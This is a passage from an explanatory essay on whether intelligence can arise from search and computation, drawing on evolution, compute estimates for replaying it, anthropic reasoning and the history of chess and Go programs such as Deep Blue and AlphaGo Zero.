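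The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that aliens might understand something as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch disagrees. He argues that even if the aliens had special hardware for ideas that humans lack, it would still be a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, and a human could have one fitted.

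Deutsch applies this argument to apes too. He thinks an ape could run a fully human intellect if its neurons were intricately changed, although he considers doing this highly immoral. This is close to Vinge's aside about the cleverly rewired dog. Deutsch thinks the important difference between apes and people is in their software, and he does not claim that an ape would gain a human intellect by thinking faster. People, in his view, already have the kind of software that can explain anything.

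The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and have trouble finding the expiry date on a driver's licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that those without brain defects could, if they wanted to learn and took on the culture that goes with it. Patel then cited identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he took as evidence of differences in hardware. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. This is rather strained, since different families would have to respond to the trait in much the same way. But the twin data don't refute universality, because IQ tests measure what people can do now, in limited time, and Deutsch accepts that genes can influence a person's initial software.

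A comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger objection. It argues that a truly universal machine must have unlimited memory and be reprogrammable without restriction, and that a human brain meets neither condition. People cannot wipe their brains and load new programs, so innate structures may constrain them permanently. Finite memory also limits which theories a person can entertain, so it is in effect a limit on quality. Deutsch's answer would be to add memory, but Patel doubted that people could expand their memory and speed so easily. Nobody knows whether a human mind could use a vastly larger working memory and still think in its own way.

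Even if they could, being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one, and the poodles had trouble finding it. Deutsch grants that nobody could solve some problems within the age of the universe, such as finding the shortest route through a very large number of cities. A mind could be universal in his sense and still need 10³⁰ years to find an explanation that another mind finds in an afternoon. If the quicker mind's advantage lay in how it searched, borrowing its hardware would not help a human much. The human would also have to adopt its methods. Deutsch would call that learning, but somebody would still have to find the methods first.

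## Natural selection as a blind search

Human brains are a product of natural selection, in which organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Nothing in this process understands or foresees anything, yet it produced people who prove theorems. This might seem to show that enough trials can make up for any lack of intelligence.

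In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec drew an encouraging lesson from this for engineers. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and he thought animal minds gave the same assurance about intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in two steps. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell out what the argument takes for granted:

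1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life.

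In another version of the argument, the engineers need no ideas about intelligence, only computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as took place in nature. The proposal is to get from a simple program to a human mind by using enough computation, so it depends on how much computation that would take.

Neither version claims that evolution tried genomes at random until one worked.

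### The space of genomes

The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated in 2004 that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. The lower figure must be too low if bacteria count as creatures, because Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today. But even 10⁴⁰ is tiny compared with the number of possible genomes. DNA has four letters, so there are 4ᴸ sequences of length L, and 10⁴⁰ trials would cover every sequence of up to 66 letters. A typical gene has a thousand letters or more. The human genome has about three billion, and the number of possible sequences of that length has about 1.8 billion digits.

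A vast number of genomes would produce an intelligent animal, so evolution didn't have to hit one particular sequence. But nobody expects a random string of three billion letters to produce any animal. Baum concluded that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

Each new organism is a slightly altered copy of organisms that survived long enough to reproduce. A human baby has around 70 new mutations among the billions of letters it inherits, and most make no noticeable difference. Dawkins's weasel program uses the same cumulative selection, but it compares each copy with a stored target phrase, and evolution has no such target. Mutations are blind because they arise whether or not they would help, but selection determines which genomes the next mutations will alter. Evolution is therefore a search guided only by feedback from which organisms survive and reproduce.

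Biologists often picture natural selection as movement across a fitness landscape. Every possible genome is a point on a map, its neighbours are the genomes one mutation away, and its height is the expected number of offspring of an organism with that genome. Selection tends to move a population uphill, so it reaches high peaks well if long, gentle slopes lead to them, and badly if they stand alone on a flat plain.

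The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows how much a search method's performance depends on the landscape. It states that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible landscape. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible landscapes. If A scores 1, four landscapes remain, and B scores 1 in exactly two of them, as does C. The same is true if A scores 0. Testing A therefore gives no reason to prefer B to C, and no rule for choosing the next candidate does better on average than any other.

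William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, argued in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch* that Darwinian evolution could not produce complex life unless somebody had supplied a suitable fitness landscape. But nearly all the landscapes that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over are random noise, in which a genome's fitness has no connection with that of its neighbours. Real landscapes are not like that, or a baby with 70 new mutations would have no better chance of survival than one with a random genome. Physics accounts for some of the connection, since a slightly better lens forms a slightly sharper image. The theorem does show that selection is not a universal method, and that its success on Earth depended on the problem as well as on the number of trials.

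The number of creatures also overstates how much searching they did together. The physicist David MacKay modelled a population in which each gene contributes to fitness independently. Without sex, the population gains about one bit of information per generation, because useful mutations in different individuals compete. Sex can combine them in one descendant, and the gain can rise to about the square root of the genome's size in bits, or 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits. But different animal species usually can't combine their useful mutations. *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* points out that everything a species has accumulated disappears when it goes extinct, and that most species have left no descendants.

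### Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), the biologist Richard Lenski and three colleagues tested how much intermediate rewards matter. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population descended from a program of 50 instructions, drawn from a set of 26, that could only copy itself.

Programs could read binary numbers and earned extra processing time if they output any of nine logical functions of them. Harder functions earned more: the simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The instruction set contained only one logical operation, NAND, which outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. Building EQU takes at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement, and the shortest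 version the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. There are about 8 × 10²⁶ possible sequences of that length, though more than one would work.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations of 3,600 programs each. It evolved in none of another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, even though each went through tens of millions of programs. With no successes in 50 runs, the chance of success per run is probably below 6%, compared with 46% when the simpler functions also earned rewards.

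The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many. Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first occurred. No single simpler function was essential, so a population that missed one route could still reach EQU by another.

The complaint that the weasel program contains its own solution applies only partly to Avida, which rewarded programs for what they did and didn't compare them with a stored finished program. Lenski and his colleagues still chose the nine functions and their rewards. They showed that a series of useful steps can lead a blind process to something it would otherwise be very unlikely to reach, but they could not show that such a series exists in nature all the way to human intelligence.

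### The computation in evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to repeat such a series, if there is one. They count neurons rather than organisms because a simulation would have to run a creature's brain to find out how well the creature behaves. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there are 10²⁴ insect neurons, and they multiply this number by ten to cover other animals. They assume that 10²⁵ neurons were active for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To replay this history in one year, a simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to running 10³⁴ neurons in real time.

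The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second of simulated time, and a realistic model of the neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could take up to 10,000 times more, while models that treat many neurons as a unit might need as little as one operation per neuron per second. Shulman and Bostrom put the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Multiplying their figures gives about 10³⁴ at the low end, so 10³¹ may be a slip.) The most powerful supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach about 10³¹ after a century.

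Engineers could avoid much of this work. Natural selection favors intelligence only when its benefit to reproduction outweighs the extra energy and slower growth it requires. Much selection acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that removing such waste could reduce the work by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't tell whether it would be 5, 10 or 25.

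The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when companies might be able to afford the computation for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ operations per second. Over the whole period, this comes to

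10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

Today's roughly seven billion humans, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations per second, about as many as all nematodes.

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom give a speed that a computer would have to sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their range comes to 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, which includes hers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on her report, gives the figure as 10⁴⁵. That number matches a separate estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil, who started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun.

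Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the neurons. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so anyone replaying evolution would also have to simulate a world. He doesn't know how detailed that world would have to be. Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, which is negligible here, but simulating a realistic planet could take vastly more computation than simulating the brains on it. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe another critic's extreme proposal to simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom. Even at one operation per atom per second, which is almost certainly too little, this would take 10⁶⁰ operations.

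Cotra thought that simulating the environment would probably take less computation than simulating the brains. She noted that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. In the EA Forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, a commenter estimated the computation available for simulating a whole planet. An extra 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second would hardly change the total, and would provide about 10¹² operations per second for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface. He compared this to giving each square its own high-end graphics card. But the same computation divided among nematodes would give each worm only a few thousand operations per second, and he calculated that a graphics card for every worm would add about seven orders of magnitude. The answer therefore depends on whether the worms' experience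 matters, which nobody in the discussion could establish.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid counting animals. Like Erdil, they began with the energy the Earth received over a billion years. Erdil converted this energy into computation using the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, with large downward adjustments. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human body, since most sunlight never powers information processing, and calculated an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations.

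This is hard to reproduce, though it appears to agree with Cotra. The Earth receives about 4 × 10³³ joules in a billion years. A human body uses about 100 joules a second, so if its brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 10¹³ operations per joule. At that rate, the Earth's energy would support about 4 × 10⁴⁶ operations. The lower figure must include further discounts totalling a factor of about a million, presumably for energy that no organism used. The method also probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

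A direct replay of evolution is infeasible at any of these totals. A computer that performed 10²¹ operations a second, a thousand times as many as the first exascale supercomputers, would need about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹. If engineers could cut the number of operations by 25 orders of magnitude, it would finish in well under a second. The plan's feasibility therefore depends almost entirely on how far people can improve on natural selection, which takes knowledge as well as hardware.

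### Luck that observers can't see

Even these figures assume that simulating one Earth would be enough to produce intelligence. Workable designs for intelligence may be so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether this outcome was rare or common, which Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. We therefore can't simply count our existence as one success in one trial, and anyone who wanted to repeat the process reliably might have to simulate 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets.

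Philosophers have not settled how to reason about such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You were certain to be in those rooms after heads but had a 1% chance after tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn anything about your room. Learning that you are in the first ten rooms then favors heads by the same factor, so the odds end up even.

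The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. Even evidence that favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one would barely matter. Some philosophers distrust the assumption for this reason, since it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that humans evolved doesn't help at all in judging how easily intelligence evolves, so one has to look for evidence that observers were not bound to find.

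One such kind of evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Human observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* compares 35 traits across 17 major animal lineages and finds that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) stand out for complex brains and cognition.

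These cases count against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to tool use takes extraordinary luck. They don't cover the last stage, from tool use to human-level intelligence, which no other living species has reached. The lack of other examples is weaker evidence that this stage is difficult than it seems, since the first species to reach it may take over the niche or drive its rivals extinct. Shulman also points out that the common ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible kind of nervous system, which all its clever descendants inherited.

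Biologists disagree about whether nervous systems arose only once. Comb jellies, which are gelatinous sea animals, may have branched off from other animals before sponges, which have no neurons. If so, according to Nautilus, either the ancestor of all animals had a nervous system that sponges later lost, or comb jellies evolved theirs separately. Detlev Arendt, who studies the origin of neurons, told Scientific American that he was undecided. A separate origin would make it less likely that neurons needed an extremely unlikely event to evolve.

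The timing of evolution gives a different sort of evidence. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed before their habitable period T ends, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore

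(t/T)ⁿ.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through that total span. If intelligence required seven hard steps, only about 21% of the planets that produce it before becoming uninhabitable would do so this early. If it required a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would, so there were probably only a few hard steps.

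This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking several locks by trial and error within an hour. People who succeed will report similar times for a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years, because anyone who needed more than an hour failed. A single step could be hard enough to make intelligence as rare as 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

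The model suggests that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor, but it can't determine whether one did. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thinks the selection effect might raise Cotra's estimate by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷, or not at all if all the important abilities developed within the last ten million years. Erdil's estimate relies on a particular model of how civilisations arise and spread, so it is much less secure than the evidence about octopuses.

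### Brains against evolution

Human brains have produced things that natural selection never had. This was the background to a series of 2008 blog posts about how quickly AI might improve itself, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky argued that brains are far better than natural selection at searching for designs. A useful mutation takes many generations to spread, and selection usually can't favour a change that helps only after several others have occurred. A person can imagine a change, reject it without anybody dying, and alter several parts of a design at once. For billions of years, only natural selection produced complicated machinery on Earth, and somebody who extrapolated from its pace would never have predicted that a species of ape would soon reach the Moon. Yudkowsky saw this as a case of a better searcher quickly doing what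 selection had not done in all that time.

Hanson gave much of the credit to culture. Humans can copy one another's discoveries, so useful ideas build up across generations. His example of how little even a brilliant group can do alone was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement and the way one success helps with the next explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

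The archaeological record partly supports Hanson. People with roughly modern anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they had no farming, writing or cities. These developments came in the last 12,000 years and weren't mainly due to changes in the individual brain. But chimpanzees have had as long as we have since our lineages split. They live in groups and learn some tool use from one another, yet their discoveries don't build up the way ours do. Accumulated culture can explain how many human minds together achieved what one could not, but only because each of those minds could already understand and improve on what others had done.

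### Evolution and the training of AI models

Training a present-day AI model appears to take far less computation than evolution did. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals perform that many in about two seconds. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the animals about 50 seconds. A training run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would match about 14 hours of evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years.

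Ahuja and Schmidt remark that if computation were all that mattered, a model like GPT-4 should manage about as much as the world's nematodes do in a second. But it can write essays and programs, so they doubt that counting operations is a good way to measure what it takes to develop intelligence.

Part of the explanation is that training is a much more closely guided search. Natural selection tests a whole organism and gets little more than a count of its offspring. A training program works out, for each of the billions of adjustable numbers in a model, which direction of change would reduce its errors, and then adjusts them all together. The difference resembles the one between checking a whole line of Shakespeare and checking every letter. (People also run evolutionary searches over computer programs, in which language models now propose the mutations.)

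But these models also learn from text that people wrote, so the training estimates leave out most of the work that went into the result. Around 100 billion people have ever lived. If they lived a billion seconds on average, and their brains performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, they have performed about 10³⁵ operations in total. This is a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution, but 200 million times the estimate for Grok 4. Only a small part of that thinking influenced a written text, and the text records conclusions without most of the failed attempts behind them. A model can learn calculus from a textbook without repeating the centuries of work that led to it.

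One participant in the EA Forum discussion argued that training data supplies a rich environment with almost no extra effort. Another replied that a learner can't act on a fixed collection of text and see what happens, as an animal can with its surroundings. Recording the outcome of every action a learner might try would mean filling in a giant lookup table. Text is most useful where people have already explored, and a system that has to go further needs a way to test its own ideas.

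The small size of these training runs compared with evolution is therefore good evidence that building a capable system now does not take 10⁴¹ operations. But the models start with the results of a search that evolution and human culture have already carried out, so the runs are poor evidence of how much computation a search would need if it had to start without human beings.

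## Chess and Go

Board games allow a cleaner test than evolution does. The rules define a win, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and one Go program became stronger than any person without studying human games. Ratings also let researchers compare the benefit of more search with the benefit of better judgement about which moves to search.

The basic method is game-tree search. A program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own next moves, and so on. If a player has b options at each turn, there are bᵈ positions to consider d turns ahead, counting each player's turns separately. A chess player has about 35 options on average and a Go player about 250. Looking four turns ahead means considering 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. For ten turns, the numbers are 2.8 × 10¹⁵ and 9.5 × 10²³. A computer examining 200 million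 positions a second would need 160 days for the chess positions and 150 million years for the Go positions.

Faster computers can search only slightly deeper by brute force. If b is the average number of legal moves per turn, a tenfold increase in speed adds log 10 / log b turns, which is about 0.65 in chess and 0.42 in Go. A computer a million times faster could look about four turns further ahead in chess and two and a half in Go.

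### Searching everything or searching selectively

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, explained how a computer could play chess perfectly in principle. As Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, describes it, the program follows every line of play to the end of the game and works backwards. At its own turns it picks the move with the best result, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the reply that is worst for itself. He estimated about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs in a game, which gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. By coincidence, this is also Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe can have performed. At a million lines a second, Shannon wrote, choosing the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years. (His figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶.)

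A practical program has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested an evaluation function that counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of available moves. Like the letter-by-letter score in the weasel program, this function gives feedback long before the task is complete, but its feedback is only approximate.

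Shannon distinguished two ways for a chess program to use an evaluation function. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. Searching three moves by each side would require about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one microsecond each. The search might also stop just after the program captures a queen, without examining the reply that captures one back. A type B program follows forceful moves, such as checks and captures, much further and ignores most of the rest. Human experts are extremely selective. In an experiment Shannon cites, a chess master considered only 16 lines of play and 44 positions before choosing a move.

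Shannon favoured type B, remarking that "a little selection goes a long way". He estimated that a player choosing moves at random would have about a 10⁻⁷⁵ chance of winning a game against the grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik.

But a type B program can discard a brilliant sacrifice because it looks bad at first sight. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this danger. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best reply. It then examines move B and finds a reply that wins its queen. It can ignore all the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. This pruning never changes the program's choice of move.

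If the program always examines the best move first, pruning reduces the number of positions from bᵈ to about 2bᵈᐟ². For ten turns of chess, that is about 100 million instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵, so the same computer can look roughly twice as far ahead. This requires a good guess about which move is best, so even an exhaustive search runs much faster with some judgement. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient methods made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, but still search some lines more deeply than others.

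### The Lighthill argument

The growth of search trees also became a well-known argument against AI. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, surveyed it for Britain's Science Research Council. His survey appeared with other scientists' comments in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973). He attributed much of the field's disappointing progress to the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in possible combinations as a problem gets larger. In theorem proving, he wrote, this growth quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers.

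Lighthill thought programs succeeded only if they used a great deal of human knowledge about their particular problem. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human," since people had written the evaluation functions and the computer mainly looked a few moves ahead quickly.

The arithmetic supports Lighthill on hardware, since each tenfold increase in speed adds less than one turn to a full search. He was also right that the programs of his day owed their strength to human knowledge. But a program can beat a person without searching to the end of the game. Computers kept getting exponentially faster, and each extra turn of depth improved their play. Lighthill also reported that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess, which left people as the only source of chess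 knowledge. Learning programs did prove applicable to chess, but only several decades later.

In his July 1972 survey of artificial intelligence, James Lighthill predicted that the successes of the next 25 years would come from specialised programs that drew heavily on human experience. A program of this kind beat the world chess champion in May 1997.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two, according to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001).

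Deep Blue ran on 30 connected computers, each with 16 chips designed for chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together, the 480 chips could have searched about a billion, but the machine averaged only a fifth of that. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among chips because the result from one branch determines which others the program can skip. A chip must either wait for that result or search positions it might have been able to skip.

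In three minutes, the machine could examine 36 billion positions. That is enough to search every line of play to a depth of just under seven turns, or about thirteen with perfect pruning.

Deep Thought 2, an earlier machine by the same team, searched 3 to 5 million positions a second and had an Elo rating of nearly 2,600, about 200 points below Kasparov. A player with a lead of D Elo points has odds of about 10^(D/400) to 1 of winning, so a 200-point lead gives roughly a 75% chance. Deep Blue was about 50 times faster, which by itself would let a full search look only one turn further ahead, or two with perfect pruning.

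Deep Blue's designers had concluded from Deep Thought 2 that they needed to fill gaps in its chess knowledge, and that a deeper search should also be more selective. They built evaluation terms from chess books into the new chips and added others to correct known weaknesses of computer players. Hsu calls speed "secondary" but still important, and says the team changed the weights of positional features between games of the match.

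Deep Blue relied partly on brute force. It examined 100 million positions for every one that Kasparov did, which suggests that it was far worse than he was at choosing where to look. But its search would have been useless without an evaluation function, because a search of thirteen turns rarely reaches checkmate, and a program that recognised only checkmate would usually have no basis for choosing between moves. The Avida populations rewarded only for the hardest function had the same problem.

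Later programs played much better at similar search speeds. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) reports that the chess program Stockfish 8 examined 10 to 100 million positions a second on an ordinary personal computer and had a rating of about 3,300. Kasparov's was about 2,800. Ratings for people and programs come from different pools of opponents, so the 500-point difference is only rough. Still, Stockfish was probably much stronger than Deep Blue while examining fewer positions, so its advantage came from better evaluation and better choices of what to search.

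None of this expertise transferred easily to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that adapting such programs to other problems required considerable human effort.

### Why the recipe failed in Go

In three minutes, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could search every line of Go between four and five turns ahead, or eight or nine with perfect pruning. This is not very far in a game that often lasts more than 200 turns.

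Evaluating positions was an even bigger problem in Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a reasonable idea of who is ahead. All stones in Go are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty turns. Programmers could not write a good formula for that value. In 1998, the year after Deep Blue's win, a strong amateur gave one of the best Go programs a head start of 29 stones and still beat it.

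A partial solution was to have the computer finish the game many times with more or less random moves and count how often each side won. A single random game reveals almost nothing, but thousands give a rough estimate of who is ahead. Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to decide which branches to explore next. It made Go programs much stronger, but not strong enough to beat top professionals.

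In 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. It used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values set by training. A policy network estimated which moves were worth considering, and a value network estimated who would win. According to AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind (2017), this training began with thousands of games between human players.

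### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v that estimates the winner.

The program uses these outputs to guide a tree search. For each move, it records the network's initial probability P, the number of times N the search has tried the move, and the average value Q of the positions that followed. At every step it selects the move with the highest Q plus a bonus proportional to

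P / (1 + N).

If the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 1%, the first starts with a bonus forty times as large. If the search tries the first move 39 times and never tries the second, their bonuses become equal, and the program will switch to the second if its average value is no worse. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable, then adjusts according to the results.

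When the search reached a new position, the network evaluated it once, and the program updated the averages for the moves that led there. During training, the program repeated this 1,600 times before each move. It then chose a move with a probability based on how often the search had tried it. These probabilities usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities did.

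They also became the network's training targets. If the network gave a move 5% and the search ended up giving it 60%, training adjusted the network to give that move a higher probability in similar positions. It also adjusted v towards the eventual winner of the game, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The quantity that training tried to minimise was

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages the network from memorising particular examples. The improved network guided the next round of searches, which produced better targets. Whereas Deep Blue's searches did nothing to improve its later judgement, AlphaGo Zero's changed the network permanently. The program had a perfect verifier for finished games, because the rules of Go determine the winner. Training language models on their own successful answers relies on a related idea.

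In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. If those games averaged 200 moves, its search ran between one and two trillion simulations. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the search could have reached only a tiny fraction of them. AlphaGo Zero still beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

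Silver and colleagues also trained a network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of training. Human beginners learn early about ladders, sequences of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

The clearest measurement of what search adds comes from a larger network trained for 40 days. Without search, the network played its most probable move and had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185.

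By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1. Nobody has played enough games to check this, and the formula may not be reliable for such large gaps. But even without search, looking at each position only once, the better-trained network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. That version needed a large search on 176 graphics processors to reach its rating of 3,144 in the same tournament.

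### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The rules are simple and the board can be any size, so he could make the game harder by changing only the board size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, and saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training.

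Over the range in which more computation helped, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's training computation won roughly two games in three. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their computation, and the highest number wins. Every number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so a player who draws c times as many as the opponent has c to 1 odds of winning. On the Elo scale, those odds would add 400 points for each tenfold increase in computation, fairly close to the 500 he measured.

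The comparison is weaker support than it seems for the view that skill is just a matter of trying more things, because the computation went into adjusting networks with feedback. A program that spent it on unguided guesses would not have improved in the same way. The difference between 400 and 500 points also grows with computation. With a thousand times as much, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 in the random-number contest and about 5,600 to 1 at the measured rate. Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* offers some support by reporting, in its 2024 review of earlier experiments, that ratings also grow steadily with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

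Jones had expected that a sudden jump in strength might reveal a key insight, but he found only smooth improvement. This doesn't rule out insights, since an overall rating can rise smoothly even if a program acquires individual skills suddenly.

He then varied the amount of search each trained network could use on the 9 × 9 board, from 1 position to 512. With ten times as much training, a network needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Training has the advantage of happening only once, while search has to be repeated at every move. But each search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

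Training and search can replace each other only within limits. Once a program searches just one position, more training cannot reduce its search any further. Each network's rating rose with more search, then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a bending curve to the same data and predicts the results of larger searches from those of smaller ones.

### Strong chess without search

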